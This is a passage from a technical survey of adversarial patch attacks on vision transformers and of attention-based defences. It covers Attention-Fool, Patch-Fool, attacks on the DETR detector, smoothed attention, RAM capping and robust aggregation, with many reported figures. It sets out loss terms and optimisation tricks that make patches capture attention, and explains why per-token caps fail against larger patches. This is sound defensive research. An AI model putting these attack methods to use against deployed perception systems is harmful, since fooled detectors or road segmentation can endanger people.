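A transformer multiplies each pixel by a trained weight that depends on the pixel's place within its tile. If a patch moves by one pixel, all of its pixels meet different weights, and some land in the next tile. If it moves by 16 pixels, it fills another tile exactly and its pixels meet the same weights as before. Gu and colleagues moved finished patches without optimising them again:

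| Shift along one axis | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels | 0.31% | 8.43% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels | 0.48% | 4.26% | 18.19% |

Gu and colleagues call patches moved to fill another tile "highly effective". That is reasonable for DeiT-tiny, but on DeiT-small the moved patch keeps only about a seventh of its original effect. The pattern also appears with patches 112 pixels wide, which fooled DeiT-small on 34.5% of pictures after a 16-pixel shift and on 5.25% after a 4-pixel shift.

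These earlier attacks require exact alignment only when the patch is made for an exact place, although *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) presents it as a general requirement. When Gu and colleagues ran their attack at random places, where the patch usually covered parts of several tiles, it still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of pictures.

A universal patch is usually larger than a single tile. One that covers 5% of the picture is 50 pixels wide, so it contains at least four whole tiles wherever it is placed. It can sit at 256 different offsets from the tile grid, and the same pixels produce different tokens at each offset, so a universal patch meant for any position must work at all of them.

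### Transformers with less attention, or none

Gu and colleagues also attacked MLP-Mixer, which cuts the picture into tiles as a vision transformer does but has no attention. Instead, it mixes the tiles using trained weights that stay the same for every picture. Its fooling rate was 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's. Attention is therefore the most likely cause of DeiT's weakness, because cutting a picture into tiles is not enough to explain it.

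Swin was about as robust as the convolutional networks. It restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring tiles and shifts the windows between layers, so in any one layer a patch can draw attention only from tiles in its own window. LeViT, which combines convolutions with attention, was between the two groups in robustness.

### Why ordinary attacks neglect attention

An attacker who follows gradients may leave much of this weakness unused, as Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed. The output of an attention head is the product of attention weights and values. If $X$ is the table of tokens, $A(X)$ the attention weights and $W_V$ the matrix that produces the values, the product rule gives, in Lovisotto and colleagues' shorthand,

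$$\nabla_X\,\big[A(X)\,X\,W_V\big]=\big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X+A(X)\,1_X\big]W_V$$

where $1_X$ is a table of ones. One term describes how a change in the patch alters the attention weights. The other describes how it alters the values while the weights stay fixed. In most layers of the transformers they measured, the attention term was typically about 20 times smaller. It was larger in the last few layers and reached almost half of the value term in one small model.

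As the table of scores and weights shows, an ordinary token starts with a score so low that raising it slightly adds almost no attention. The attacker's gradient steps therefore tend to change the patch's values instead, although a large increase in its score might do far more damage.

### When one key can capture many queries

Lovisotto and colleagues then asked how easily an attacker can misdirect attention at all. They filled a table with random tokens and let the attacker change only one of them, by at most $\epsilon$ per entry. The attack counted as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave that token an attention weight of 0.99 or more. The necessary $\epsilon$ fell under three conditions:

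- The matrices that produce queries and keys have larger weights, which amplify a small change in the token.
- The queries and keys have more entries, so that many small changes add up.
- The average of the tokens is further from zero.

The last condition is the least obvious. In this set-up, the query matrix multiplies a token by $-w$ and the key matrix multiplies it by $w$. If the tokens average $\mu$, the queries cluster around $-w\mu$ and the keys around $w\mu$. All queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving a key in that direction increases its similarity with all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key closer to some queries would move it away from others.

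No real model has two matrices with opposite signs, as this set-up does, but trained transformers meet similar conditions. Their queries and keys have many entries, and the normalisation step before attention can shift the tokens away from zero. Lovisotto and colleagues also measured the largest factor by which the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this factor was 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B (the Base versions of the two model families).

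### Attention-Fool

Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that rewards high attention scores directly, before the softmax flattens the gradient. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the term is the average score that the $n$ queries $q_j$ give to the patch's key $k_{p}$:

$$L^{h,l}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{p}}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad L=\log\sum_{l}\sum_{h}e^{L^{h,l}}$$

The attacker maximises $L$ together with the usual classification loss. The largest terms dominate the sum of exponentials, so the attack concentrates on the heads and layers that are easiest to capture. Before computing the scores, the attacker divides the queries and keys of each head by their average length, because otherwise heads with long vectors would dominate. Without this step, the attack was far weaker than one with no attention term. Another version of the loss counts only the class token's query.

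Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner, optimised separately for each picture. The table gives robust accuracy, and its last column uses the class-token version. "Momentum" means each step also follows the direction of earlier steps.

| Model | Clean | Ordinary loss | With momentum | With momentum and attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
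| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel pictures | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-tiny | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel pictures | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

A patch covering 0.5% of the picture can thus reduce ViT-B's accuracy to almost zero. Targeting attention accounts for part of the improvement, but much of it comes from momentum, an optimisation technique unrelated to attention. For ViT-B, momentum alone lowers robust accuracy by 10.4 points and the attention term alone by 10.9. For DeiT-tiny, momentum clearly matters more.

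Testing with the patch in the corner also overstates ResNet-50's robustness, since its robust accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1% when the patch was in the centre. The transformers' results changed much less, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' findings.

In targeted attacks, the attention term hardly helped. With momentum, the patch made ViT-B predict the chosen class in 42.7% of pictures and DeiT-B in 75.2%, and adding the attention term changed these figures by less than two percentage points. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two parts of the loss need different weights for targeted attacks, and they tried only one target class. Still, most universal patches are targeted, and the case for using an explicit attention term in them is weaker than the untargeted results suggest.

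### One token against a whole detector

The clearest evidence that capturing attention can cause errors comes from attacks on DETR, an object detector in which a transformer processes the feature map of a convolutional network. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the picture, near the top left corner. They aimed the attention term at one of the at least 625 tokens in the first transformer layer and optimised the patch to make the detector miss objects. They ignored boxes that lay mostly under the patch, to exclude the effects of covering an object.

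They also repeated the test after replacing the targeted token with the one from the clean picture, but left the rest of the patch's influence in place. The table gives mean average precision on 100 photographs, for DETR with ResNet-50 and with the deeper ResNet-101.

| Patch | ResNet-50 version | ResNet-101 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary loss | 34.9 | 31.8 |
| Ordinary loss, clean token restored | 39.0 | 33.4 |
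| With attention term | 21.0 | 2.1 |
| With attention term, clean token restored | 51.9 | 48.9 |

Restoring one token removes most of the damage from the attention-based patch. In the ResNet-101 version, attacking only attention and ignoring the detector's output was just as damaging and brought the score to 2.05.

For the ordinary patch, restoring the token recovered only a few points. That patch may have drawn attention through neighbouring tokens, since the convolutional network spreads its influence, or worked mainly through its values. The experiment shows that attention capture can ruin a detector, but not that every successful patch works this way.

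### Patch-Fool and token attacks

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, also rewarded attention, but they measured it after the softmax. They first chose the tile that received the most attention in the fifth layer of the clean picture. They then maximised the classification loss together with the attention weights that all tokens give to that tile:

$$J=J_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

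$J_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the classification loss, $a_p^{(l,h,i)}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the tile $p$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. When the gradients of the two parts conflict, the attack removes the conflicting component.

Fu and colleagues report that the attention term modestly lowered DeiT-B's robust accuracy under a one-tile attack, from 22.1% to 19.0%. When they added the two parts of the loss without removing conflicts between them, the attack became much weaker, and robust accuracy rose to 63.5%. Lovisotto and colleagues tried the Patch-Fool loss with their own optimiser and a fixed position. ViT-B kept 17.5% robust accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the ordinary loss with momentum. This agrees with their argument that the softmax flattens the gradient, although a loss developed with one optimiser may also work less well with another.

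Fu and colleagues also varied how much of the tile the attacker controls. With about 25 pixels changed in one tile, DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet-50, at 69.0% against 57.0%. With about 200 of the tile's 256 pixels changed, DeiT-small was less robust, at 16.6% against 26.5%. The attacker apparently needs to control most of a tile to exploit the transformer's weakness.

The results for faint changes are less settled. Fu and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 8 of 255 brightness levels and found DeiT-small more robust, but Gu and colleagues found DeiT slightly more vulnerable under a similar limit. Fu and colleagues used ready-made models and selected the most promising tile, while Gu and colleagues matched the models' training and averaged over positions. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

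Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, tested a wider range of off-the-shelf models. Their attack selects the tiles to which the loss is most sensitive and changes them using the gradient, with no attention term. They conclude that transformers are generally more vulnerable to such attacks, but their single-tile results are mixed. Robust accuracy was 69.1% for a small Swin, 59.5% for a standard vision transformer, 54.5% for a version of ResNet-101 and 38.3% for ResNet-50.

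The standard vision transformer probably looks robust here because the attack was weak. Its clean accuracy was 85.0%, the same as that of the ViT-B whose accuracy Lovisotto and colleagues reduced to 0.1%. The weak attack may also explain the high figure for Swin. But Joshi and colleagues found some evidence that Swin's shifted windows help, by training versions with different shifts. Robust accuracy against 16-pixel patches was 33.5% without a shift, 42.5% with a shift of two and 38.1% with a shift of three.

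### Do universal patches work in the same way?

Almost all the patches described so far are image-specific. When Gu and colleagues moved a one-tile patch to another image, it fooled DeiT-small only 2.1% of the time and DeiT-tiny 6.4%. Patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image, fooled them 13.4% and 21.5% of the time. Patches transferred slightly better between images on DeiT than on ResNet. Universal patches the size of one tile rarely succeed either.

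Attention could still help a universal patch. If the queries of most pictures lie in the same region, a key that draws attention in one picture should draw it in others. But the patch must also pass on a value that works for every picture. Gu and colleagues used Karmon and colleagues' method to optimise some patches over many pictures and positions. They could recognise parts of the target object in these patches for both DeiT and ResNet, which suggests that content matters in both designs. In Lu and colleagues' attack on robots, the patch worked across many scenes, but the term that draws attention made almost no difference.

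Hongwei Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* that a universal patch usually gives its tokens a large norm in the early layers, and that these tokens then attract an abnormal amount of attention. Their defence restricts the attention weights. The idea is similar to feature norm clipping, which two of them, Cheng Yu and Jiansheng Chen, had also worked on.

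### What layer normalisation does to a long token

The link between norm and attention is less direct than this account suggests. As *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes, a standard vision transformer applies layer normalisation to every token before attention:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-m}{s}+\beta$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained constants. This step removes the token's scale, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, the tokens (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, so they have the same keys and receive the same attention. Lengthening a token without changing its direction therefore cannot draw more attention in that layer.

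A large norm can still go along with high attention. The token that enters the first layer is the sum of a vector computed from the tile's pixels and a vector for its position. If the patch makes the pixel vector very large, normalisation leaves little of the position vector, so the patch almost completely determines the direction of the key.

The norm also matters in later layers, because the model adds each layer's output to the unnormalised token. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a token of length 2 turns the token by 27 degrees, but a token of length 20 turns by only 3 degrees. A long token therefore keeps its direction for longer, and if that direction attracts attention, it can keep doing so through many layers.

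In both cases the direction of the patch's token draws the attention, and the norm helps the patch set or keep that direction. Increasing the norm of only the patch's token at the input to the first layer would test this. Attention in the first layer should stay the same, and any change in later layers would show how much the norm contributes. If this argument is right, clipping a token's norm, as FNC does with feature vectors, would not reduce the attention the token draws in the next attention step.

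### Long tokens in ordinary pictures

Large norms are also common in pictures without a patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In its largest model, about 2% of the tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm. These large norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform background, where a tile resembles its neighbours.

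These long tokens hold little information about their own tile but much about the whole picture. A simple classifier identifying an aircraft's model from one token was right 79.1% of the time with a long token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the transformer reuses uninformative tiles as storage. When they gave it a few extra tokens for storage, called registers, the picture's tiles no longer produced long tokens.

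Tokens with large norms often receive much of the class token's attention, but a token can also draw a lot of attention without having a large norm. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found such tokens in DINOv2-L. This finding may depend on the layer at which norms are measured. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured them at the end of the last layer, where this model's norms drop sharply according to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026). One layer earlier, Ma and colleagues measured an average norm of 523 for the tokens that draw the most attention and about 54 for other background tokens.

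Ma and colleagues also tracked tokens through the model's layers for 100 photographs. The tokens that later developed large norms first took in an unusual amount of information from the class token, around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate on them around layers 18 to 20. When they stopped tile tokens from attending to the class token, the average norm of these tokens fell by 76%, and their share of the class token's attention fell from 29% to 12%. Norm and attention thus have a common cause here, but blocking it also changes the tokens' content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

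Jiang, Dravid and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They found that fewer than ten units in the sixth layer produce the long tokens in a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions. When they switched these units on at any tile they chose and off everywhere else, the long token moved to that tile, and the class token's attention moved with it. Layer normalisation removes the token's length, so the units presumably attract attention through the direction they give the token.

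The layer where a long token appears may help to show whether a patch caused it. In ordinary pictures, long tokens appear around the middle of the network, while Hongwei Yu and colleagues describe large norms from patches in the early layers. A long token in an early layer is therefore more suspicious than one in a later layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found long tokens in several smaller models, so a defender cannot assume that only very large transformers have them.

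There is also some evidence that attackers exploit exceptionally large internal values. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports this for adversarial attacks in general. However, the defence it proposes, a few secret extra tokens, also works on smaller models that lack such values, so these values can't be the only weakness.

High attention to a region can even protect a model. Jiang and colleagues tested pictures with a misleading word written on them, which can make a model name the word instead of the object. Moving the long tokens onto the word improved robustness to this attack by 43%. The long tokens replaced the local content of those tiles, so the class token no longer received information about the word from them, even though long tokens normally attract its attention.

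## Smoothing, capping and restricting attention

Each attention head's matrix has a row for every token that takes in information and a column for every token that supplies it. When a patch captures attention, most of the weight in many rows falls on the patch's tokens, so a few columns have very large total weights. The defences in this section limit a column's total weight or the damage a large total can do. Like feature norm clipping, they apply the same operation to every image, whereas *STRAP-ViT* and similar methods first single out suspicious tokens.

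### Dividing the scores by a temperature

The simplest change comes from Gu and colleagues, who call it smoothed attention. They divide every score by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{Z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{k}e^{Z_{ik}/T}},\qquad T>1$$

$Z_{ij}$ is the usual score between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the resulting attention weight. The Base vision transformer divides its dot products by 8, so a temperature of 1.2 raises the divisor to 9.6.

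The table shows the attention weight of one token among 197 when all the others have a score of 0.

| Score of the one token | $T=1.0$ | $T=1.1$ | $T=1.2$ | $T=1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| 8 | 94% | 88% | 80% | 71% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |

Smoothing has the least effect on tokens with very high scores, which the defender most needs to suppress. At a temperature of 1.2, a token with a score of 12 loses almost none of its attention, while a token with a score of 4, which might belong to the object in a clean picture, loses more than 40%. An attacker can also cancel the effect by raising the patch's score from 8 to 9.6, which brings its attention weight back to 94%.

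Gu and colleagues tested temperatures from 1.0 to 1.3 on DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, using image-specific patches. They present the results as curves without listing the values. They report that smoothing made both models more robust and rarely reduced clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, but the gain on Swin was tiny, which they attribute to Swin's design. They don't say whether they optimised new patches for each temperature. If they reused patches made at a temperature of 1.0, the curves would overstate the benefit, because those patches were not optimised to offset the smoothing with higher attention scores.

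Gu and colleagues also argue that when the patch holds nearly all the attention, smoothing should bring the updated token closer to its value in the clean picture, because it returns some attention to the other tokens. They write this as a general inequality, but it does not always hold. If a patch draws no extra attention and leaves the updated token unchanged, smoothing can only move that token away from its clean value.

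A network trained with the temperature in place could learn to undo it, because making the query matrix 1.2 times as large restores exactly the scores it would have had without smoothing. The defence therefore has its clearest effect on an already trained model, which then has to work with flatter attention than it was trained for.

Flatter attention also has a drawback. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Accumulated Trivial Attention Matters in Vision Transformers on Small Datasets*, point out that many small attention weights can add up and outweigh the useful ones. When they suppressed the small weights, accuracy on two datasets of small images rose by up to 2.3%. Smoothing instead increases the small weights. In the example with a score of 4, it raises the combined share of the other 196 tokens from 78% to 87%.

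### A restriction designed for universal patches

Hongwei Yu and colleagues designed their defence specifically for universal patches. It restricts the attention matrix so that the patched region has less influence. This should work better than reducing the tokens' norms, because layer normalisation removes differences in norm before attention.

They tested the restriction on ImageNet with white-box universal patches. According to their abstract, it improved robustness while clean accuracy remained "satisfactory". The abstract doesn't define the operation or give accuracy figures, so it is evidence that the restriction improves robustness, but not of how much. The result is still relevant because it concerns universal patches, whereas the tests of smoothing and the main tests of the next method used image-specific ones.

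### Capping single weights and dropping others

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues proposed the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM) in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*. It is meant for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The first of its two steps limits how much attention any single token can receive. If $A$ is a score, $N$ the number of tokens and $c$ the chosen cap, the new score is

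$$A'=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{1+|A|}+1\right)\log\left((N-1)\,\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

The softmax then turns the new scores into weights as usual.

The fraction $A/(1+|A|)$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a number between 0 and 1. The new score therefore lies between 0 and the logarithm on the right. A token gets its largest possible weight when its own score is at the top of this range and all the others are at 0:

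$$\frac{(N-1)\frac{c}{1-c}}{(N-1)\frac{c}{1-c}+(N-1)}=c$$

No attention weight can exceed $c$, whatever the picture contains. This is a proof about a single weight, not about the model's answer.

The second step is random dropout. RAM sets each attention weight to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining matrix by the values:

$$M'=\mathrm{dropout}(M,p),\qquad y=M'V$$

$M$ is the matrix of capped weights, $V$ is the table of values and $y$ is the output. Networks normally use dropout only during training, but RAM also uses it afterwards, so that a patch's token has some chance of being ignored each time the network runs.

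Yuan and colleagues got the best results with $c=0.3$ and $p=0.5$. With these settings, the formula restricts attention much more than a simple cutoff at 30% would. With 197 tokens, the new scores can range only from 0 to 4.4. If one token has an original score of 8 and the others have 0, their new scores are 4.2 and 2.2, and the first token's weight drops from 94% to 3.5%. Even an infinitely high original score would give it a weight of only 4.5% if the others stayed at 0. Its weight could approach 30% only if the others also had very negative original scores.

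The experiments suggest that this squeezing matters more than the nominal cap. Yuan and colleagues used SegFormer, a segmentation transformer, and ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 classes. In the "Permute" attack, the attacker tries to make the model replace every class in the picture with one that isn't there. Yuan and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's output and the attacker's target labelling. For each class, they divided the area where both assign that class by the area where either does, then averaged the results over classes. A low overlap is good for the defender.

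Without a defence, the overlap was 49.3%. The first step of RAM alone, with caps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, lowered it to 35.1%, 34.1%, 35.6%, 37.6% and 37.7%. Even the loosest cap therefore brought an improvement of almost twelve points, and its result was less than three points worse than that of the 0.2 cap. Dropout on its own lowered the overlap only to 46.8%. Adding dropout to the 0.3 cap lowered it from 34.1% to 33.7%, a very small improvement given that dropout makes the model's output random.

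### What the segmentation results measure

Yuan and colleagues compared RAM with smoothed attention on five models. The table gives the percentage overlap with the correct labelling on clean pictures, where higher is better, and with the attacker's labelling under the Permute attack, where lower is better. Nonlocal is a convolutional network with one added attention step, and the other four models are transformers.

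| Model | Clean: original | Clean: smoothed | Clean: RAM | Attacked: original | Attacked: smoothed | Attacked: RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal with ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 32.0 | 14.6 |
| Segmenter with ViT | 49.7 | 44.8 | 49.1 | 70.4 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
| UPerNet with DeiT | 45.4 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 79.2 | 75.1 | 51.7 |
| SeMask with Swin | 49.4 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 30.6 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
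| UPerNet with Swin | 47.6 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 22.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |

RAM beats smoothing on every model under attack and loses at most 1.2 points on clean pictures. Smoothing loses up to 4.8 points, so Gu and colleagues' finding that it rarely reduces clean accuracy does not hold for segmentation. They also found only a tiny gain on Swin, but in segmentation smoothing lowered the attacker's overlap by more than a fifth on both Swin models and by only about a twentieth on DeiT.

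These figures describe how well the attacker imposed one particular labelling. A model can resist that and still be wrong almost everywhere. Yuan and colleagues also counted the pixels outside the patch that the model labelled correctly during the attack:

| Model | Clean, original | Attacked, original | Attacked, smoothed | Attacked, RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal with ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 9.1% | 21.9% | 25.6% |
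| SegFormer | 82.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% | 13.9% |
| SeMask with Swin | 83.0% | 34.5% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| UPerNet with Swin | 82.3% | 41.6% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

RAM cut the attacker's overlap on SegFormer by nearly a third, but SegFormer still mislabelled 86% of the pixels, and the Swin models mislabelled about half. The second table is more relevant for a car that has to find the road, and RAM's gains there are between 6 and 17 points.

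Undefended models without attention did better than attention models defended with RAM. The attacker's overlap was 5.9% for a model based on ConvNeXt and 9.6% for one based on PoolFormer, which replaces attention with simple pooling. RAM therefore closes only part of the gap between models with global attention and those without it, although these models also differ in other ways.

Yuan and colleagues ran ten attacks, including two they had adapted to the defence. Both extend an existing attack, one by also rewarding uneven attention and the other by also rewarding attention to the patch. Against SegFormer with RAM, they were less successful than the attack they extended, with overlaps of 30.8% and 31.2% compared with 33.7%. They were also weaker than that attack on the undefended SegFormer. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, was the most successful against RAM, at 39.1%.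 The adapted attacks are therefore weak evidence about the worst case, since an attacker who knew about RAM would have done better with the original attack or AutoAttack.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain, 2024) attributes the weakness of attacks on vision transformers to gradient masking, in which a model is vulnerable but its gradients are too uninformative to guide the attack. The paper's remedy involves rescaling the scores before the softmax. RAM could make the masking worse, because the slope of $A/(1+|A|)$ falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 1/81 at a score of 8. One result is evidence against masking as the main explanation. Attention-Fool, which rewards the raw scores before RAM squeezes them, reached an overlap of 34.1% on SegFormer, compared with 37.5% for a plain gradient attack. If the squeezing merely hid a weakness in the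 attention scores, Attention-Fool should have done better than the plain attack.

### A cap per token and a patch of many tokens

A cap on individual attention weights protects best against a patch the size of one tile. A universal patch that covers 5% of the picture is 50 pixels wide. In each direction, it touches four tiles at 15 of the 16 possible offsets from the tile grid and five at the other, so it touches 16, 20 or 25 tokens in total.

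Suppose a defender caps every attention weight at 0.02, about four times an equal share, and gives any excess to the other tokens. The patch's tokens can still receive up to 32% of the attention if there are 16 of them, and up to 50% if there are 25. They may receive less, since the patch covers some of their image tiles only partly. Between four and nine tiles lie wholly inside the patch, and if only their tokens reached the cap, the patch would receive between 8% and 18% of the attention.

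The next table compares the operations for a patch that gives each of its tokens a score of 8, while all other tokens have a score of 0. The model again has 197 tokens.

| Operation | Share of a one-token patch | Share of a 16-token patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99.6% |
| Temperature of 1.2 | 80% | 98.6% |
| Plain cap of 0.02 | 2% | 32% |
| RAM with a cap of 0.3 | 3.5% | 39% |
| RAM with a cap of 0.02 | 0.9% | 14% |
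| Equal attention for all tokens | 0.5% | 8% |

Smoothing is almost useless against the larger patch when its 16 tokens have a score of 8. The patch receives more attention than the attack needs, and a temperature of 1.2 reduces its share by only one percentage point.

RAM's formula is stricter than a plain cap of the same size because it limits the ratio between any two weights. With a cap of 0.02, no token can receive more than four times as much attention as another. But so low a cap also leaves the model little ability to focus on any particular part of the image. At the extreme, a cap of 1/197 makes the logarithm in the formula zero, and every token receives the same attention regardless of the image.

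The measurements on SegFormer fit this account. With a patch 100 pixels wide, RAM cut the attacker's overlap by 57%, from 31.7% to 13.7%. The cut shrank to 41% at 125 pixels, 32% at 150 and 23% at 175, where the overlap was still 42.7%. Larger patches cover more tokens, and the cap applies to each token separately.

Dropout has the same weakness. At a rate of 0.5, a query drops a given token half the time, but it drops all 16 tokens of a patch only about once in 65,000 times. It usually drops about half of them, and the rest still pass on their values.

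A defender could instead cap the combined attention weight of each square block of neighbouring tokens. For a block of five by five tokens, a cap of 15% would be slightly above the 13% that the block would receive if attention were spread evenly. The cap would limit attention to any single patch that fits inside a block, but not the combined attention to two patches placed far apart. It would also restrict attention to large objects, since their tokens are also neighbours.

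### What a capped patch can still pass on

The cap limits the weight of a patch's tokens but leaves their values unchanged, and a universal patch is optimised to make those values consistent. Suppose the patch holds 32% of the class token's attention and all its values point towards "toaster". The other tokens, which come from an ordinary photograph, hold 68%, but their values point in many directions, and on average perhaps only 30% of their length counts towards the correct class. If all the values have equal length, the patch contributes 0.32 to its class and the rest of the picture contributes 0.20 to the correct one.

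In a standard vision transformer, layer normalisation limits the length of the value vectors, whereas a patch in a convolutional network might produce features of unlimited length. This limit makes a cap on attention more useful, because the patch can't make up for a small share of attention with ever longer value vectors.

The cap also applies to each layer separately, and the effect of the patch accumulates. As a rough illustration, assume that in every layer each token keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from attention. If the patch receives a share $s$ of the attention in each of $L$ layers, the part of an ordinary token's content that comes from the patch grows to

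$$u=1-\left(1-\frac{s}{2}\right)^{L}$$

After twelve layers, a single token capped at 0.02 accounts for 11% of the content, and a 16-token patch that holds 32% of the attention accounts for 88%. Even if attention is spread equally, so that the same patch holds only 8%, it accounts for 39%. Real layers can amplify or discard what they receive, so these numbers are not predictions, but they show why a limit that looks strict in one layer can still let a patch have a large effect across the whole network.

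### Replacing the weighted average

Another way to deal with harmful values is to change how attention combines them. The workshop paper *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (Mu and Wagner, 2021) replaces the weighted average in attention with a robust aggregate, which a few extreme values cannot change much.

The ordinary attention output is the point $y$ that minimises the sum of squared distances to the values $v_j$, each weighted by its attention $a_j$. Squaring makes distant values count heavily. One common robust alternative uses the plain distance:

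$$y_{\mathrm{mean}}=\arg\min_y\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-y\rVert^2,\qquad y_{\mathrm{robust}}=\arg\min_y\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-y\rVert$$

When the values are single numbers, the second formula gives the weighted median. If a token with 5% of the attention has the value 100 and all the others have the value 1, the weighted average is 5.95 and the weighted median is 1.

The median limits the patch's influence only while the patch receives less than half of the attention. Above half, the patch's value becomes the median, so a patch that receives 94% of a row's attention would completely determine the result. A robust aggregate therefore cannot replace a limit on attention, but the two could work together. A plain cap of 0.02 per token keeps a 16-token patch at 32%, though a patch touching 25 tokens could reach half.

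A patch that controls fewer than half of the values can still influence the median. If it controls 32% and makes them all very high, the median moves from the middle of the clean values to roughly their 74th percentile. The attacker can no longer move the output outside the range of the clean values, but can still shift it up or down within that range.

The median also has a drawback on clean pictures, because it ignores any minority with unusual values. If a bird fills two tiles of a large sky and those tiles draw 30% of the attention, the ordinary average includes the bird's features, while the median might return the value for sky. For vectors, the second formula also can't be solved directly, so the model has to approximate the solution step by step for every query in every head.

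### Does spreading attention make a model more robust?

Smoothing and capping both spread attention over more tokens. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue that this is desirable in general. Their model is also called PatchGuard but is unrelated to the defence by Xiang and colleagues. It detects and locates anomalies, such as defects in manufactured parts or tumours in brain scans.

A layer's attention degree is the average number of tokens to which each token attends. Among brain scans sorted into five groups by attention degree, the groups with a higher degree lost less accuracy under attack. This is a correlation across scans, and those that produce broad attention may be easier for other reasons.

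They also offer a mathematical argument. Let $S$ be the attention matrix and $\delta$ the change in the input tokens that an attacker needs for a desired change in the output. Then

$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le\lambda_{\max}(S^{+})\,\lVert U\rVert$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $S$, which undoes $S$ as far as possible, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. $U$ collects the remaining terms, including the desired change. If each token attends only to itself, the eigenvalue is 1. Nafez and colleagues say that the eigenvalue is usually larger when attention is spread out, and conclude that the attacker then needs a larger change.

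The conclusion doesn't follow, because the inequality gives an upper bound on the necessary change and a claim of robustness needs a lower bound. Equal attention to all tokens is also a counterexample to the trend. Averaging a second time changes nothing, so the matrix is its own pseudo-inverse and its largest eigenvalue is 1, the same as when each token attends only to itself.

The experiment is better evidence than the derivation. During training, Nafez and colleagues added a penalty on the last layer's attention:

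$$R=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j,k}A_{ijk}\,\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk}\le\tau)}$$

$A_{ijk}$ is the attention weight from token $j$ to token $k$ in head $i$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ is an equal share of the attention. The penalty falls when the small weights grow, and the large weights must then shrink because each row adds up to 1.

The table gives the results for finding anomalous pictures. The score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random anomalous picture above a random normal one, so guessing would give 50.

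| Collection | Clean, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | Attacked, no penalty | Attacked, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (industrial parts) | 89.3 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| VisA (industrial parts) | 90.1 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| BTAD (industrial parts) | 88.6 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| BraTS2021 (brain scans) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 81.0 |

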